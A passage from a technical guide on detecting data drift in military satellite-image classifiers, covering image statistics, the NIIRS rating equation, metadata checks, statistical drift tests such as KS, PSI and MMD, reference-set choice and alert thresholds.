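Here φ is the latitude and h is the hour angle, which is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon. The declination δ is the latitude at which the sun stands overhead, and it ranges from 23.4 degrees north in June to 23.4 degrees south in December. At 50 degrees north, about the latitude of Kyiv, the noon sun is 63 degrees high at the June solstice and 17 degrees high at the December solstice. A vehicle 3 m tall therefore casts a 1.5 m shadow in June and a 10 m shadow in December at the same time of day.

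The sun is at the same elevation in mid-morning and mid-afternoon, but shadows point in different directions, so a monitor should store the sun's azimuth as well as its elevation. The hour is still useful for thermal cameras because the ground and vehicles stay warm for some time after sunset.

### Six image statistics

DataEval's *Acting on Results* lists mean, standard deviation, entropy and sharpness among the statistics its software computes for each image. The share of saturated pixels and the level of noise are also useful. In the table, I is the brightness of a pixel, N is the number of pixels, and p(k) is the share of pixels with brightness k. Brightness in an 8-bit image ranges from 0 to 255.

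| Statistic | Formula | Rises with | Falls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness (μ) | ΣI / N | High sun, long exposure, snow, cloud | Low sun, shadow, wet ground |
| Contrast (σ) | √(Σ(I − μ)² / N) | Hard shadows, mixed terrain | Haze, overcast light |
| Entropy | −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k) | Varied ground, noise | Full cloud, open water, fresh snow |
| Sharpness | Variance of L | Fine detail, noise, software sharpening | Poor focus, motion blur, haze |
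| Saturated share | (Pixels at the lowest or highest value) / N | Glare, overexposure, deep shadow | Exposure that suits the scene |
| Noise | √(π/2) × (mean size of D) / 6 | High sensor gain, fine texture | Averaging, heavy compression |

L is the Laplacian, which measures how much a pixel differs from the four next to it:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4I(x, y)

L is large at sharp edges and close to zero on smooth surfaces, so its variance is high when the image contains fine detail. D is the output of a filter that multiplies each 3 × 3 block of pixels by the rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1) and adds up the results. The filter gives zero on smooth gradients and on straight horizontal or vertical edges, so its output is mostly noise, although leaves and gravel also contribute.

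Sharpness, measured as the variance of the Laplacian, is the easiest of the six to misread. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 adds about 500 to the score (20 times 5²), so a blurred and noisy image can score as sharp. Haze that halves the contrast divides the score by four, even if the focus is perfect. Dividing the score by the image's pixel variance, σ², removes the effect of contrast, and comparing it with the noise estimate shows when noise has raised it.

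Mean, contrast and entropy don't depend on where the pixels are, so randomly shuffling the pixels in an image of an airfield would change none of them. They can register a change in light or haze, but they register a change in what the image shows only if the new scene has a different mix of tones.

Software needs the right settings to measure the share of saturated pixels. Many satellite sensors record 11 bits per pixel, so their highest value is 2,047, but the file format allows values up to 65,535. Software that checks for saturation at 65,535 will never find any in these images. Satellite scenes also often have black borders that contain no data. Unless the software excludes these borders, they count as saturated and lower the mean.

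All six statistics respond to the scene as well as to the sensor. A batch from a port contains more open water than a batch from a town, so its entropy will probably be lower even when nothing is wrong with the camera. DataEval similarly warns that a single dark image may show a real night scene or come from a badly calibrated sensor.

### The NIIRS scale and the equation that predicts it

Image analysts rate image quality on the National Image Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. Each level corresponds to tasks that an analyst can do with the image. At level 5, an analyst can detect an open missile-silo door. At level 6, according to Valenzuela and Reyes, an analyst can tell a sedan from a station wagon, and at level 8 can make out a car's windscreen wipers.

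The General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) predicts the rating from the properties of the sensor and the image. Its developers fitted it to ratings that analysts had given to real images. Version 5, which NGA released in 2015, is

NIIRS = 4.274 − 3.32 log(GSD) + 3.32 [1 − exp(−1.9/S)] log(RER) − 2.0 [log(RER)]⁴ − 1.8/S

with GSD in metres and logarithms to base 10. RER, the relative edge response, is the share of the brightness step at a sharp edge that falls within one pixel. S compares signal with noise: it is the difference in signal between a surface that reflects 15% of the light and one that reflects 7%, divided by the noise. The literature often calls S the "signal-to-noise ratio", and Valenzuela and Reyes warn that the ordinary ratio of that name can be several times larger.

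With a GSD of 0.50 m, an RER of 0.34 and S = 30, the equation gives a rating of 5.0. Doubling the GSD lowers the rating by one level. If noise cuts S to 5, the rating falls to 4.3, the same as for a clean image with a GSD of 0.81 m. Soft edges lower the rating more when the image is noisy, because the equation assumes that analysts will sharpen the image with software, and sharpening amplifies noise.

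A predicted rating is convenient because it combines resolution, sharpness and noise in one number, and NITF has a field for it. But a finer GSD can offset extra noise and leave the rating unchanged, so a monitor should also track the separate quantities. The prediction has a standard error of about 0.3. Version 3 of the equation also gives ratings about 0.3 higher than version 4 for the same inputs. Many people still use version 4, although NGA has declared it obsolete. Two suppliers could therefore report different ratings for equally good images.

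The rating also depends little on viewpoint. In the satellite example, tilting the view by 30 degrees lowers the predicted rating by only about 0.26, less than the equation's error, although similar angles sharply lowered scores in the Atlanta experiment. Cota, Florio and colleagues say the scale's main drawback for engineers is that it is tied to the human observer. A classifier can fail on an image that an analyst would prefer, as the solar-panel network did on images with finer detail than those it was trained on. NIIRS is best treated as one more input to compare with the reference set, and a high rating does not guarantee that the classifier will do well.

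### Missing and wrong metadata

In Esri's table, −999.99 in the predicted NIIRS field means that no value was available. If software treats that code as a number, one missing value in a batch of 100 images rated 5 lowers the average to about −5, and the monitor will raise a false alert about a severe loss of quality. Developers should convert such codes to blanks before any calculation.

The share of missing values in each metadata field is also worth monitoring. If 2% of the reference images lack an off-nadir angle and 60% of a new batch do, the new images have probably come through a different supplier or processing chain. Filling the gaps with the average from the reference set would make the new batch look more like the reference set than it is.

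Images often lose their metadata before they reach the classifier. Software cuts a NITF scene into tiles and saves them in a simpler format such as PNG, without the extension fields. Security staff may also remove positions and sensor names before they pass images on. The fix is to read the fields before the conversion and store them in a table under an identifier that stays with every tile. A monitor on a network that isn't cleared to hold exact coordinates can store derived values, such as sun elevation rounded to the nearest five degrees.

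### Measuring before and after preprocessing

Classifiers need inputs with a fixed size and range of pixel values, so software first resizes each image and rescales its values. This preprocessing can make a shift harder for a monitor to detect even though the shift still affects the classifier. Suppose a classifier trained on images with a ground sample distance (GSD) of 0.50 m receives images taken at 1.0 m. Software resamples them to 0.50 m by inserting new pixels between the old ones. A tank that spanned 7 pixels now spans 14, as in training, and the new GSD matches the training data. But the image still has only the detail of a 1.0 m image, because the inserted pixels just blend their neighbours. To detect the difference, a monitor needs the original GSD from the metadata or a measure of the resampled image's sharpness.

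Preprocessing can hide changes in brightness and contrast in the same way. Many pipelines subtract each image's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation. Every image then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a monitor placed after that step cannot detect changes in brightness or contrast. Another common step is stretching the tones. If software turns the darkest 2% of pixels black and the brightest 2% white, about 4% of pixels will be saturated in every image, whatever the sensor recorded.

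Measurements from the original image avoid these blind spots, but they don't describe what the classifier receives. For example, a clear image might have a contrast of 40 and a hazy one a contrast of 10, both with a noise level of 2. After software divides each image by its contrast, the noise is 0.05 in the clear image and 0.20 in the hazy one. The two images now have equal contrast, but the hazy one reaches the classifier with four times as much noise.

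Measuring at both points also helps to locate a fault. If the original images have changed but the processed ones haven't, preprocessing may have removed the change, at least as measured by the chosen statistics. If the originals look normal but the processed images have changed, the likely cause is the software, perhaps an update that altered the tone stretch or swapped the colour channels. This works only if the reference set includes the original images and the developers measured them with the same code. Many training collections keep only the finished tiles, so a monitor can compare images only after preprocessing.

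### Checking metadata against the pixels

A visible-light image of Tokyo time-stamped 12:00 UTC should be dark, because it is 9 p.m. there. If it is bright, someone has probably entered local time in the UTC field. Developers can use the reference set to find each sensor's usual brightness range at each sun elevation, and the monitor can then flag images outside that range. Shadows allow a finer test when an object's height is known, since a 10 m mast should cast a 10 m shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon.

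The monitor can also check the recorded GSD against objects of known size. A car 4.5 m long should span about 15 pixels at 0.30 m, and if it spans nine, the true GSD is 0.50 m. Low sharpness with a fine recorded GSD suggests that someone has resampled the image, although poor focus has the same effect. High brightness with low contrast and low entropy suggests cloud, even when the cloud-cover field in the metadata is zero. Fresh snow produces similar statistics, so the monitor should check the date and the snow-depth field before attributing them to cloud.

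DataEval, whose development the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has supported under contract, can also do the reverse check, from pixels to metadata. Given a set of flagged images, it calculates how closely each metadata field is associated with being flagged. If nearly all the blurred images come from one sensor, that sensor is the obvious thing to check first. According to the documentation, such an association doesn't prove a cause. Sensors often differ in where and when they fly as well as in their optics, so the blur may have another cause.

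## How is a new batch of images compared with the training data?

After measuring every image, a monitor has two tables of numbers, a long one for the reference set and a shorter one for the new batch. It then calculates how much the tables differ and how likely a difference that large would be by chance. The methods come from general statistics, and most published advice on them concerns bank loans, medical records and everyday photographs.

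For example, developers might train a classifier on satellite images taken at off-nadir angles of up to 40 degrees, most of them from nearly overhead. A new batch might then contain many more images taken at large off-nadir angles.

| Off-nadir angle | Training share | Share in new batch | Training, running total | New batch, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
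| 10–20° | 30% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 20–30° | 20% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Over 30° | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

### Measures for a single variable

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two running totals:

KS = max |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

F(x) is the share of the batch with a value of x or less, and F_ref(x) is the same share of the reference set. Here KS is 0.40, because 70% of the training images but only 30% of the new ones have angles of 20 degrees or less. According to DataEval, KS responds best to changes in the middle of a distribution and less well to changes in its tails. F and F_ref both start at 0 and end at 1, so they have little room to differ near either end. If 3% of a batch comes from angles far steeper than any in training, those images can produce a gap of at most 0.03.

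The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up the squares of all the gaps, one for each image in the two sets together:

W = Σ (F(z) − F_ref(z))²

With equal numbers of reference and new images, each bin in the example holds a quarter of the total, so the average squared gap is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0) / 4 = 0.085. DataEval recommends this statistic for slow, diffuse changes such as an ageing sensor, which produce many small gaps and no large one. It also offers the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. The Mann-Whitney test is robust to outliers but misses a change in spread if the median stays the same.

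The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two running totals plotted against the variable. It equals the average distance the reference values would have to move to match the new ones, in the variable's units. Each bin in the example is 10 degrees wide, so the distance is 10 × (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.30) = 10 degrees. An operator can understand "views are on average 10 degrees steeper" without training in statistics.

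The Wasserstein distance also distinguishes some changes that KS does not. Suppose a training set is spread evenly over the four bins. In one new batch, 20% of the images move from the first bin to the second, and in another, the same 20% move from the first bin to the last. KS is 0.20 for both batches, but the Wasserstein distance is 2 degrees for the first and 6 degrees for the second. Models trained on near-overhead views of Atlanta did far worse as the angle grew, so the larger move deserves more concern.

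Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records a credit model was built. With q for the reference share of each bin and P for the new share, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give it as

PSI = Σ (P − q) ln(P / q)

The four bins contribute 0.416, 0.041, 0.041 and 0.416, so the PSI is about 0.91. Credit analysts commonly treat a PSI above 0.25 as a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes the PSI as a symmetrised form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another.

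The PSI does not depend on the order of the bins, so both batches in which 20% of the images moved have a PSI of 0.44, regardless of how far the images moved. It is also unstable when a bin is nearly empty. If a bin is empty in one set but not in the other, the PSI is infinite, so programmers usually replace the zero with a small share. The size of that share can determine the result. If 5% of a batch falls in a bin with no training images, that bin adds 0.19 to the PSI when the zero is replaced with 0.1%, and 0.54 when it is replaced with 0.0001%.

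*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such bin can dominate the index and set off false alarms. It compares the PSI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set lies from the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is less sensitive than the PSI. Its value for the off-nadir example is 0.11.

Du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a much simpler measure, the overlap. It takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds them up. In the example, that gives 10 + 20 + 20 + 10 = 60%, so the two sets have 60% of their distribution in common.

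Sensor names, regions and other categories have no natural order. KS doesn't suit them, because its value would depend on the order in which somebody listed the sensors. The usual choice is the chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed count O in each category with the count E to expect if nothing had changed:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The chi-squared statistic, X², also works for ordered bins. If a new batch of 100 images has observed counts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four bins, and the expected counts based on the training data are 40, 30, 20 and 10, then X² = 120.8. With four bins and no real change, X² would average about 3. This calculation treats the training shares as exact, which is reasonable when the reference set is much larger than the batch.

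A batch of 1,000 images with the same shares would have an X² of 1,208, but its PSI, KS and Wasserstein distance would not change. X² measures how strong the evidence for a change is, and the other three measure how large the change is. Monitoring requires both because a very large batch can provide overwhelming evidence of a trivial difference.

Binning also hides differences within a bin. In this example, PSI is the same whether a batch's steep views are all at 31 degrees or all at 39. KS and the Wasserstein distance don't need bins, so it is better to compute them from the original angles.

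### Comparing several variables jointly

Some changes can be detected only by comparing variables together. Suppose that half of a training set shows steep views at midday and the other half shows overhead views at dusk. In a new batch, half the images show steep views at dusk and half show overhead views at midday. The shares of steep views and of dusk images haven't changed, so every single-variable measure is zero, yet no image in the batch has a combination of view and time of day found in the training set.

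Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does so with a similarity score for each pair of images, which statisticians call a kernel. A common one is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here x and y are the lists of measurements for two images, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the lists, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

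MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the batch) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, new images resemble reference images as much as reference images resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. For example, suppose two reference images are at 5 and 15 degrees, two new images are at 25 and 35 degrees, and σ = 10. The similarity within each pair is 0.61, and the average similarity between reference and new images is 0.22, so MMD² = 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.22, or about 0.77.

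No simple table shows whether 0.77 is large, so software runs a permutation test. It pools the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the real one. Four images can form two pairs in only three ways, and the real arrangement gives the largest MMD² of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. Chance would produce a gap this large a third of the time, so two new images are no evidence of drift, however different they look. With larger sets there are too many possible splits to try them all, so software tries a random sample.

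MMD requires measurements on a common scale, or brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 will outweigh a GSD that varies between 0.3 and 0.6 m. The test misses real changes if σ is far too small, because no image then counts as similar to any other, or far too large, because all images then count as similar. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) bases σ on the median distance between images in the two sets combined, which is a common choice. Computation grows with the square of the total number of images, so comparing 500 new images with 10,000 reference images involves about 55 million pairs.

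The other main joint method trains a second classifier, a "domain classifier", to tell reference images from new ones. If it can't do better than guessing, the two sets are practically alike. It must be tested on images it wasn't trained on, because a flexible model can memorise which training images are new even when the two sets don't really differ. Rabanser and colleagues train it on half of each set, then use a binomial test to check whether its accuracy on the other half is better than chance.

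DataEval instead divides the images into several parts, tests the domain classifier on each part in turn and reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new image gets a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen reference image, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the off-nadir example, a domain classifier that knew only the angle bin could reach an AUROC of 0.75 at best. It would classify about 70% of the images correctly if the two sets were equally large.

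A domain classifier can also pick out the images that are most typical of a change. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which researchers had long assumed was split at random. Many of the images that the domain classifier placed most confidently in the test set were sixes, and the sixes in the training set turned out to be rotated slightly to the right. An analyst monitoring a military classifier would probably find a page of the 20 new images most typical of a change more helpful than a p-value.

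Rabanser and colleagues found that running a separate KS test on each variable, with a correction for the number of tests, detected simulated changes about as well as MMD, which tests all the variables jointly. Separate tests also show which variable changed, so they are a sensible place to start for metadata and image statistics.

### What embeddings add

Shuffling an image's pixels leaves its mean brightness, contrast and entropy unchanged but changes its embedding, because the network computes the embedding from shapes, textures and their arrangement. Embeddings can therefore reveal changes in content that no metadata field records, such as a new type of terrain or vehicle.

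Developers usually take the embedding from the layer just before the network's final classification step, as Almansour and Tonguz did in their comparison of drift-detection tools. In ResNet-18, a small standard network, it is a list of 512 numbers. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) writes the embedding of an image x as

r = g_θ(x)

where g is the part of the deployed model that extracts features and θ stands for the model's current parameters. The monitor then compares the embeddings from a recent window of images with those from a reference window. Since r depends on θ, retraining the classifier changes the embedding of every image, and developers must then recompute the reference set. A separate, general-purpose network avoids that chore. However, it may respond to differences that don't affect the deployed classifier and miss others that do.

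A vehicle that fills 15 pixels of a large tile has little influence on the tile's embedding. A DataEval guide shows how to compute one embedding for each object that a detector has outlined, which puts the emphasis on the targets. But this leaves out any object that the detector misses, such as a vehicle hidden by new camouflage.

Many different images can share one embedding, so images can in principle change while their embeddings stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't offer their methods as a defence against deliberate attack. This matters more for military users than for most, because an enemy has reason to look for changes that the monitor can't detect.

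Embeddings are also hard to interpret. An operator who gets an alert that "feature 175 has changed" can't tell from it whether the cause is fog or a new camera. Distances between images also become less informative as the number of features grows, because all images tend to become about equally far apart.

Another option is to compare the classifier's output scores. DataEval can calculate the entropy of the scores for each image, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the score for each class. Scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. If a new batch has higher entropies than the reference set, the classifier is less confident in its labels for the new images. Comparing entropies avoids flagging image changes that don't affect the scores, but it also misses errors made with high confidence.

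### The DataEval tutorial

DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* applies four of these methods to everyday photographs of people, animals, vehicles and household objects. It uses the 5,717 training images of the 2012 VOC collection as the reference set and the 5,823 validation images as a stand-in for operational data. A ResNet-18 turns each photograph into 512 numbers. The four methods are a Cramér-von Mises test on each of these numbers, MMD, a domain classifier, and a nearest-neighbour method that measures how far each new image lies from the most similar reference images.

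None of the four detected drift, as one would hope for two sets from the same collection. When the tutorial added random noise to the validation photographs, all four detected drift. The Cramér-von Mises test detected a shift in 508 of the 512 embedding features, and the domain classifier reached an AUROC of 0.9997.

In a further test, the first 40% of the photographs were clean and the rest noisy, and the software checked them in five consecutive chunks. All four methods correctly passed the first two chunks and flagged the last three. One clean chunk came close to a false alarm. Its AUROC was 0.62, below this test's limit of 0.65 but above the 0.55 that the tutorial used for the whole set. Consecutive files in a collection, like consecutive images from a satellite pass, may resemble each other more than a random sample would.

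The tutorial shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence of how well the software detects real drift. The noise affected every photograph in the noisy set, whereas a real change may affect only a few images or alter them subtly. The tutorial also doesn't measure whether the noise made any classifier less accurate.

### New mix or unseen conditions

Two quite different batches can have the same shares as the off-nadir example. The views over 30 degrees could all lie between 30 and 40 degrees, as they do in training, or between 45 and 55, where there are no training images. The table assumes that angles are spread evenly within each range.

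| Measure | Steep views at 30–40° | Steep views at 45–55° |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| KS | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein distance | 10° | 16° |
| Images outside the training range | 0% | 40% |

The batch with steep views at 30–40 degrees contains familiar conditions in new proportions. The classifier trained on such views, and developers can check its accuracy on the steep images in their test set. They have no test results for views at 45–55 degrees, and in the Atlanta experiment a model trained on views of up to 25 degrees found almost no buildings in views beyond 40 degrees.

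PSI and KS are identical for the two batches. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the batch with unseen angles, but a new mix of angles within a wider training range could also produce a distance of 16 degrees. A per-image range check distinguishes the two cases. The monitor stores the lowest and highest training values of each variable and calculates the share of new images outside those limits. For the off-nadir angle, that share is zero for the batch with familiar angles and 40% for the batch with unseen angles.

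One bad training record can make this check miss unfamiliar values. If somebody entered 85 degrees for a single training image by mistake, every angle up to 85 would count as familiar. Developers can avoid this by storing limits that leave out, say, the lowest and highest 0.5% of training values. About 1% of ordinary images will then fall outside the limits for each variable, so the monitor should react only to a clearly higher share.

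A range check also passes images that fall into gaps in the training data. If the training angles run from 0 to 10 and from 30 to 40 degrees, an image at 20 degrees passes although the classifier never trained on anything like it. The check also misses new combinations of familiar values, such as the steep views at dusk. Nearest-neighbour distances detect both problems. By default, DataEval's version averages the distance from each new image to its 10 closest reference images and tests whether these averages are larger than those of the reference images themselves. An image in a gap has a larger average because it has no close neighbours. A new mix with more images of rare but familiar kinds can also raise the average slightly, because their neighbours lie a little further away than usual.

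How well the training data covers a condition depends on the number of images that show it as well as their share of the set. If ten per cent of the images are steep views, a training set of 10,000 has 1,000 of them, which is probably enough to learn from, but a set of 200 has only 20.

The same distinction can help interpret out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. According to DataEval, a batch that shows drift and contains many OOD images is the most likely to produce confident wrong labels. A few OOD images in a batch that otherwise looks normal are better reviewed individually, since they could be corrupted files or something new and important.

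### Choosing the reference set

Every measure so far depends on which reference images the monitor compares the batch with. Suppose half of the reference images were taken during the day and half at night, and every night image is darker than every daytime one. An ordinary batch of night images would then have a KS of 0.50 for mean brightness, higher than the 0.40 in the off-nadir example, so the monitor would raise an alert every night.

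The mixed reference set also hides faults. If a sensor fault makes daytime images as dark as night ones, the faulty batch has a KS of 0.50, the same as a normal night batch. Against daytime images alone, the faulty batch would have a KS of 1.00, while a normal night batch would score close to zero against night images. The monitor has to select reference images by the recorded time or sun elevation. If it selected them by brightness, it would compare the faulty daytime batch with night images and miss the fault.

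Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe this problem in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* and note that a common response is to make the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss changes that matter. For simple cases, they accept comparing night images only with other night images. In their example of a camera that photographs animals, an owl in a daytime batch is a real change, although owls are normal at night.

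Splitting the reference set becomes impractical when several conditions vary. Dividing ten thousand images by day and night, four seasons and five sensors leaves 40 groups with an average of 250 images each, and some groups may be empty. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore propose a version of MMD that accounts for context, meaning any condition the user allows to vary. It holds back some of the new images, for instance a quarter. For each held-back image, it computes an MMD that gives much weight only to pairs of images that both have a similar context to that image, and then it averages the results. In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts caused ordinary tests to raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept to its intended rate.

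The method works only if the reference set includes images from the same contexts as the batch. If the reference set has no night images, for example, the method has nothing to compare a night batch with, and the range check should warn that the condition is new.

Developers must also decide what counts as context, and their choice can suppress a useful alert. If they declared the off-nadir angle to be context, the batch in the running example would raise no alert, even if the classifier was much less accurate on steep views. It is safer to label a condition as context only if tests have already shown acceptable accuracy under it.

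Held-out images in roughly the proportions that users expect in service are usually a better reference than the training set. Developers often add extra training images of rare vehicles to help the classifier learn them, and a faithful sample of operational images will not match that mix. If the comparison uses embeddings, the network may also represent the images it trained on differently from new ones of the same kind. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their feature extractors on training images but compared new images with a separate validation set.

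Some monitors compare each batch with the previous month's images. This works well for sudden faults but poorly for slow changes. If the average viewing angle steepens by one degree a month, no single comparison looks alarming, but after two years the angle is 24 degrees steeper than at the start. A monitor that uses recent images should also compare each batch with a fixed reference set.

### Tracing an alert to the metadata

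If an alert comes from embeddings, someone still has to find out what changed. One way is to split the batch by sensor, region or date and check which part differs most from the reference set. DataEval suggests measuring the difference with a divergence score that runs from 0 for matching sets to almost 1 for sets that are nearly separable.

DataEval also has two functions that connect flagged images to their metadata. For each flagged image, factor_deviation measures how far each metadata value lies from the reference median. It divides that distance by the typical distance of the reference values on the same side of the median, so a long tail on one side doesn't distort the result. In the running example, if angles are spread evenly within each bin, the median training angle is 13.3 degrees, and the typical distance above it is 9.2 degrees. An image at 50 degrees scores (50 − 13.3) / 9.2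 = 4.0. If its sun elevation and GSD score below 1, the image differs from the training data mainly in angle.

The scores make sense only for quantities with a meaningful order. But DataEval's own example includes time of day, which resets at midnight, and a sensor identifier, for which the difference between sensor 3 and sensor 7 usually means nothing.

The other function, factor_predictors, examines the flagged images as a group. It calculates the mutual information between each metadata field f and the flag g (flagged or not), which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

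I = Σ p(f, g) log₂ [p(f, g) / (p(f) p(g))]

The result is zero if the field is unrelated to the flag. If an OOD score flagged exactly the 40% of images in the batch with angles between 45 and 55 degrees, the angle would predict the flag perfectly. It would score 0.97 bits, the highest possible value when 40% of images are flagged. Latitude would score about zero if the steep views were equally common at every latitude.

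Both functions need a list of flagged images, and a batch test doesn't produce one. When a batch is a new mix of familiar conditions, there may be no single image unusual enough to flag. In that case, it is simpler to run the single-variable measures on each metadata field and see which field changed the most.

A high score still doesn't identify the cause. Suppose that all the steep views came from one newly acquired satellite. The satellite's name then predicts the flag exactly as well as the angle does, and both score 0.97 bits. The embeddings may have changed because of the angle, the new sensor's optics, or processing software that the supplier introduced at the same time but that isn't recorded in the metadata. Developers can start to separate these explanations by finding images with only one of the two known conditions, such as overhead views from the new satellite and steep views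 from an older one. If only the steep views stand out, whichever satellite took them, the angle is the more likely cause.

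## How are alert thresholds set?

DataEval's nearest-neighbour test flags drift by default when its p-value falls below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Many monitors use the same limit. The difference needed to reach it depends heavily on the number of images. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two running totals, the 5% cut-off is approximately

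cut-off = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n is the number of reference images and m the number in the batch. With 10,000 reference images, the cut-off is 0.097 for a batch of 200 and 0.017 for a batch of 20,000.

Suppose mean brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels. A gap of 0.097 then corresponds to a change of about 7 levels, and a gap of 0.017 to just over 1 level. A change of 1 level in 255 would affect few classifiers, but it would trigger an alert in a test on the large batch. A test on the small batch could easily miss a change of 5 levels.

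### Setting a minimum size of change

One remedy is to decide how large a change matters and ignore smaller ones, however significant they are. DataEval does this in a test based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The rebuilt image is usually worse when the original is unlike the training data. The test compares the average error of the batch with that of the reference set:

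z = (batch mean − reference mean) / (s / √n_eff)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error across the reference images, and n_eff is the number of images in the batch or 75, whichever is smaller. A one-sided test for an increase at the 5% level raises an alert when z exceeds 1.645. In a batch of 75 or more images, the mean error must rise by more than 1.645 / √75, or about 0.2 standard deviations, to raise an alert. Without the cap of 75, a rise of 0.012 standard deviations would raise one in a batch of 20,000.

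The cap also lowers the false-alarm rate in large batches. In a batch of 7,500 independent images, the mean varies by chance only a tenth as much as in a batch of 75, so it will practically never move by 0.2 standard deviations unless something has changed. The cap doesn't help with small batches, and with 20 images the mean must still rise by 0.37 standard deviations to trigger an alert. Statisticians conventionally regard 0.2 as a small effect, but the figure doesn't reflect any measured loss of accuracy.

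Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, build the tolerance into the test. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable change in the share of any category, and an alert then requires the chi-squared statistic to exceed the value it could plausibly reach under a change of that size. For the four off-nadir bins from the earlier example, with a batch of 200 images and a tolerance of five percentage points per bin, the 5% limit rises from 7.8 to about 26.

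Their recommended formula for δ partly defeats this purpose because it makes δ shrink as the sample grows, so a large batch could again raise an alert over a trivial change. With the settings in their banking examples and five equal categories, δ is 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers and 0.28 points for 10,000. Developers of an image monitor would do better to keep δ fixed at a value based on accuracy. They should also check the resulting limit by simulation, because the test's mathematics assumes small shifts.

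### The population stability index cut-offs

Users of the population stability index (PSI) commonly treat a value below 0.10 as no important change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and above 0.25 as a major change. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in 1994 and used them in a credit-scoring example. Lewis did not link them to a particular size of shift or allow for sampling variation.

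When nothing has changed, the PSI averages about (B − 1) / m, where B is the number of bins and m the number of new images, provided the reference set is much larger. With 10 bins and 50 images, that average is 0.18, already above the 0.10 cut-off for investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the PSI for samples of this size exceeded 0.25 in 23.6% of runs with no change. With 200 observations, it almost never did. A monitor needs roughly 170 independent images with 10 bins, or 80 with four bins, to keep false alarms at the 0.10 cut-off to 5%.

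Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the cut-offs because, with 500 observations, a shift whose true PSI is 0.1 almost never passes 0.25. This objection is weaker, because Lewis's scheme calls only for investigation at 0.1 and a larger sample measures the index more accurately. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, documentation for a statistics package, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. It also states that the PSI tends to increase with sample size, but in the simulations without a shift, high values became rarer as the sample grew.

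A more serious problem for image classifiers is that the cut-offs are unrelated to accuracy. If the share of night images rises from 50% to 75%, the PSI is 0.27, even if the classifier does equally well at night. If the share from an unfamiliar sensor rises from 0.1% to 2%, the PSI is only 0.06, though the classifier may miss most of the targets in those images. The cut-offs are tolerable for batches of a few hundred images or more until developers have measured better ones.

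### Tying a threshold to lost accuracy

Minitab advises users to consider changing the cut-offs according to how well they correspond to model performance. Developers can do this before deployment by simulating drift.

1. Agree on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, for example five percentage points.
2. Take labelled images that the classifier didn't train on, and make copies with increasing amounts of haze, blur, noise or lost resolution. For viewing angle, real images sorted by angle are better than artificial ones.
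3. Draw many batches of the size expected in service at each level of drift, and record the accuracy and the drift statistic for each batch.
4. Find the level at which accuracy has fallen by five points, and choose a limit that most batches at that level exceed.
5. Count how often unchanged batches exceed the same limit. If they do so often, use larger batches or a different statistic.

The cloud experiment by Lehmann and colleagues gives a rough example. Mean accuracy was 0.84 on clear pictures and 0.15 under full cloud, so a batch loses about five points of accuracy if 7% of its pictures are completely overcast. If these pictures are brighter than any in the reference set, they create a KS gap in mean brightness of about 0.07. A batch of 200 would usually pass the test at the 5% level, where the cut-off is 0.097, even though the loss is unacceptable. A batch of 20,000 would fail with only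 2% of its pictures overcast, which lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

A KS limit of 0.07 would suit the batch of 20,000. In batches of 200, it would give false alarms about 29% of the time, so developers should choose another statistic, such as the share of pictures brighter than the reference range. That share is close to zero in ordinary batches, so 14 overcast pictures in 200 would stand out.

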